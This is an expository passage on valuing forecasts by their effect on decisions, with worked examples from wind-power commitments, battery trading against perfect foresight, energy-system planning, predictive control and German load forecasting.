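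Some decisions depend on only one feature of a forecast. Gatsis, Topcu and Pappas (2015), in *Value of forecasts in planning under uncertainty*, use the example of a wind farm that promises a quantity of power a day ahead. Suppose it earns 1 for each unit it promises, pays 1.6 for each unit it fails to deliver, and earns nothing for any surplus. Promising one more unit earns 1 and costs, on average, 1.6 times the probability of a shortfall. The farm should raise its promise until that probability reaches 1/1.6, or 62.5 percent.

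If output is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 MW, the best promise is 62.5 MW, for an average profit of 31.25. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 50 MW, but promising that earns an average of 30. In practice the farm does not know the exact distribution, so Gatsis and colleagues treat a forecast as a set of limits on how likely each range of output is, and choose the promise that does best in the worst case those limits allow. They then calculate how much the worst-case profit would rise if each limit were slightly tighter, so the farm can see which part of the forecast is worth paying to improve.

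### Perfect foresight in battery trading

The owner of a grid battery makes money by charging it when electricity is cheap and discharging it when electricity is expensive. In a day-ahead market, the owner has to plan the schedule before knowing the prices. Researchers often compare the resulting profit with what the battery would have earned if the owner had known every price in advance. This is the most any schedule could earn, and no forecaster can reach it when prices are partly random.

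Suppose an owner can buy a megawatt-hour for 50 today and sell it tomorrow for either 30 or 90, with equal probability. With perfect foresight, the owner buys only when the price will be 90 and earns 20 on average. If nothing known today reveals which price will come, the best strategy is to buy every time, which earns 10 on average. Even the best forecasting model can then earn only half the profit from perfect foresight.

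In *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, Mukherjee and Panda (2026) split the shortfall from perfect foresight into an unavoidable part and an avoidable part. The unavoidable part is the difference between the average profit with perfect foresight and the best average profit possible with the information available at the time. The avoidable part is the difference between that best profit and what the owner actually earns. An owner whose model wrongly forecasts a price of 45 for tomorrow never buys and earns nothing, so the shortfall of 20 is half unavoidable and half due to the model. With real prices, nobody knows the best achievable profit, so an analyst cannot measure the two parts separately. But the unavoidable part is the same for every model, so any difference between two models' profits comes from the avoidable part.

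One study tested forecasting methods on 1,158 days of India's day-ahead market, from July 2023 to August 2026, for a battery that delivers 1 MW for up to four hours. Perfect foresight would have earned 6.67 million rupees a year. An owner who assumed that yesterday's prices would repeat would have earned 414,000 rupees a year less than that, and one who used the average of three statistical forecasts 243,000 less. The better forecast was therefore worth 171,000 rupees a year, or 2.6 percent of the profit with perfect foresight. Five methods that trained the forecast directly on trading results did worse than the averaged forecast, with shortfalls of 290,000 rupees or more. On 53 later days, when 62 percent of prices were at the legal maximum, most of the differences between these methods and the averaged forecast were too small to distinguish from chance.

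Mukherjee and Panda also show that a more accurate forecast can lower profit. Suppose prices will be 5 and then 10, the legal maximum is 10, and buying and then selling costs 4. A model forecasts 7 and 14. The forecast difference of 7 exceeds the cost, so the owner trades and earns 10 − 5 − 4 = 1. Lowering the forecast of 14 to the legal maximum cuts the mean squared error from 10 to 2, but the forecast difference is then only 3, so the owner does not trade and earns nothing. In the Indian data, for one of the trained methods, capping forecasts at the maximum reduced profit very little on days when it affected less than a quarter of the prices. On days when it affected between a quarter and a half, the loss was 4.4 percent of the profit that perfect foresight would have earned.

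A battery's schedule depends mainly on which hours are cheapest and most expensive. Le Roux-Tardif (2026), in *Price Information Is Not Enough*, simulated a two-hour, 1 MW battery on 939 days of the French day-ahead market between January 2024 and July 2026. The no-input baseline is a trader who knows only the average price for each month and hour of the day. The table also includes traders who receive the actual prices with independent random noise of 40 euros per megawatt-hour, about as large as the typical difference between a price and its average.

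| What the trader uses | Revenue (thousand euros a year) | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Average prices by month and hour | 47.5 | 0% |
| Noisy prices, taken at face value | 31.0 | −121% |
| Noisy prices, blended with the averages | 41.2 | −46% |
| The correct order of the day's prices, without their levels | 59.7 | 90% |
| Exact prices, but with the day's lowest and highest swapped | 28.6 | −139% |
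| Exact prices | 61.1 | 100% |

The averages alone earn 78 percent of the revenue with perfect foresight, so a price forecast can add at most 13,600 euros. An analyst who compared a forecast with zero revenue would give it credit for the daily price pattern that everyone already knows. A real trader using the averages would probably earn slightly less than 47,500 euros, because the averages include days after the one being traded.

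The traders could have ignored the noisy prices, so their poor results come from how they used those prices. Even the blending rule, which gives less weight to noisier prices, did worse than ignoring them. A likely reason is that a day's prices tend to be above or below their averages together. A battery earns nothing from such a shift, but the rule counts it as useful information and so gives too much weight to the noisy differences between hours.

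With independent noise, all the rules began to do worse than the averages at a typical error between 10 and 20 euros. As in the tests that degrade inputs on purpose, independent noise makes input errors look more harmful than they are. When Le Roux-Tardif used errors that persisted for several hours and were larger at times of day with less predictable prices, the blending rule's loss shrank from 46 to 17 percent of the possible gain.

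### Perfect foresight in energy planning

Planners use optimisation models to decide how many power stations and batteries a country should build. To keep the calculations manageable, many of these models assume that operators know all future demand and weather. The resulting plans contain errors that would not appear in any measure of forecast accuracy.

In *Dynamic Storage Operation Under Uncertainty and the Reliability Externality*, Shen, Ilic and Parsons (2026) planned the same simplified electricity system twice. Its demand, after subtracting wind and solar power, fluctuates as California's did in 2024. The operator knows future demand in one version and only the probabilities of different demand levels in the other.

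| Capacity to build (GW) | Perfect foresight | Probabilities only |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Peakers (power stations for times of high demand) | 10.7 | 12.9 |
| Baseload power stations | 11.1 | 10.6 |

An operator with perfect foresight can charge the batteries when power is cheap and discharge them exactly when power is scarcest. Without that foresight, the operator has to keep more energy in reserve, and even charges the batteries with power from expensive peaking plants in case demand rises further. Each battery is then less useful, so the system needs more power stations.

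To measure the effect on reliability, Shen and colleagues fixed the equipment at the capacities that are best when the operator knows only the probabilities. Perfect foresight then reduces the demand that the system fails to supply from 39.4 to 28.5 gigawatt-hours a year. The exact capacities are less certain than the direction of the effect, because the costs are partly chosen to make batteries attractive and the optimization method may not find the best mix.

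The assumption matters even more for storage that lasts for months, such as hydrogen in underground salt caverns. A model with perfect foresight sets the amount of hydrogen stored in summer based on how calm and dark the coming winter will actually be. Schmidt (2025), in *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight*, mentions an earlier perfect-foresight study in which the storage level implied a discharge period of nearly a decade.

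Schmidt planned a fully renewable European energy system with perfect foresight and again with limited foresight. With limited foresight, the operator stockpiles energy in case of extreme weather. The best plan also includes less onshore wind power and up to 25 percent more solar power, because sunshine is more predictable than wind. Schmidt expects the true effect to be larger, because the operator in this model still knows the weather of the current month, while real forecasts are reliable for only about ten days.

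### An oracle that knows only the probabilities

An analyst can avoid setting an upper limit that no forecast can reach by choosing a reference based on the true probabilities but not the outcome. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) does this in a simulation of predictive control, in which a controller uses a forecast to plan its next several steps.

In each simulated case, a controller commits to six moves of a vehicle-like system with a position and a velocity, before conditions turn out to be either safe or dangerous. It relies on a forecast of the probability of danger. Preciado trained that forecast on a warning signal but left out the position and velocity, which also affect the danger. The oracle controller uses the true probability instead, so the difference in average cost between the two controllers is entirely due to the forecast. That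 difference was 3.3 percent of the original controller's cost.

Preciado then tried two corrections to the forecast probabilities, each with ten coefficients fitted to the same 10,000 cases. One uses how strongly the danger would affect the cost of the controller's plan. The other uses ordinary combinations of the signal, position and velocity, without any information about the controller.

| Forecast | Average cost | Share of the gap to the oracle closed | Calibration error |
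|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.020 | 0% | 0.005 |
| Corrected using the plan's sensitivity | 2.942 | 77.4% | 0.014 |
| Corrected using position, velocity and signal | 2.922 | 96.8% | 0.020 |
| Oracle | 2.919 | 100% | 0 |

Closing 77 percent of the gap reduces the total cost by only 2.6 percent. The general-purpose correction closed more of the gap, and did so in all 200 repetitions with new data. It had an advantage here because its combinations include exactly the terms Preciado used to build the true probability.

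Calibration error, the gap between forecast probabilities and the frequency of danger in groups of cases with similar forecasts, rose as the cost fell. The original forecast gave slow and fast vehicles with the same signal the same probability, which was about right on average. Good plans depended on distinguishing these vehicles, so a forecast that did so led to better plans even though its average in each group was slightly worse.

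Such an oracle is available only in a simulation. The same corrections would have looked less effective against a reference that had access to the outcome itself, like the clairvoyant oracle for labelling dialogue.

### Better load forecasts in an energy system model

When a forecast feeds a second model, the value of improving the forecast depends on how strongly that model responds. Möbius, Watermeyer and colleagues (2023) studied the day-ahead demand forecasts that German grid operators published for 2017 to 2019 in *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts*. These forecasts were too low on average, and their errors followed weekly patterns and persisted from hour to hour. Möbius and colleagues used a simple time-series model to predict each error and correct the forecast before using it.

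The correction reduced the mean squared error of the demand forecasts by 38 percent. The original and corrected forecasts were then put into a model that calculates the cheapest way to run Europe's power stations and uses the cost of supplying one more unit of electricity as its price forecast. The correction reduced the mean squared error of the German price forecasts by only 1.75 percent.

The average combines very different results for different hours. When demand is low, many power stations with similar costs could supply the next unit, so an error of 1,000 MW in the demand forecast hardly changes the predicted price. When demand is high, each additional power station costs considerably more to run than the last, so the same error changes the predicted price more. In 2018 and 2019, the squared price error fell by nearly 15 percent in the second most expensive fifth of hours. In the cheapest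 hours it rose in all three years, possibly because the model's own errors had partly cancelled the errors in the original demand forecasts.

The study measures the accuracy of price forecasts, not anyone's profit. Better forecasts would benefit a battery owner only if they changed the predicted ranking of hours by price, while a factory that can shut down when power is expensive would benefit most from better forecasts for the expensive hours. Traders set day-ahead prices from the demand they expect, so a run with the actual demand would include information that nobody had when the auction took place. Measured demand is therefore not necessarily a perfect input for this model.
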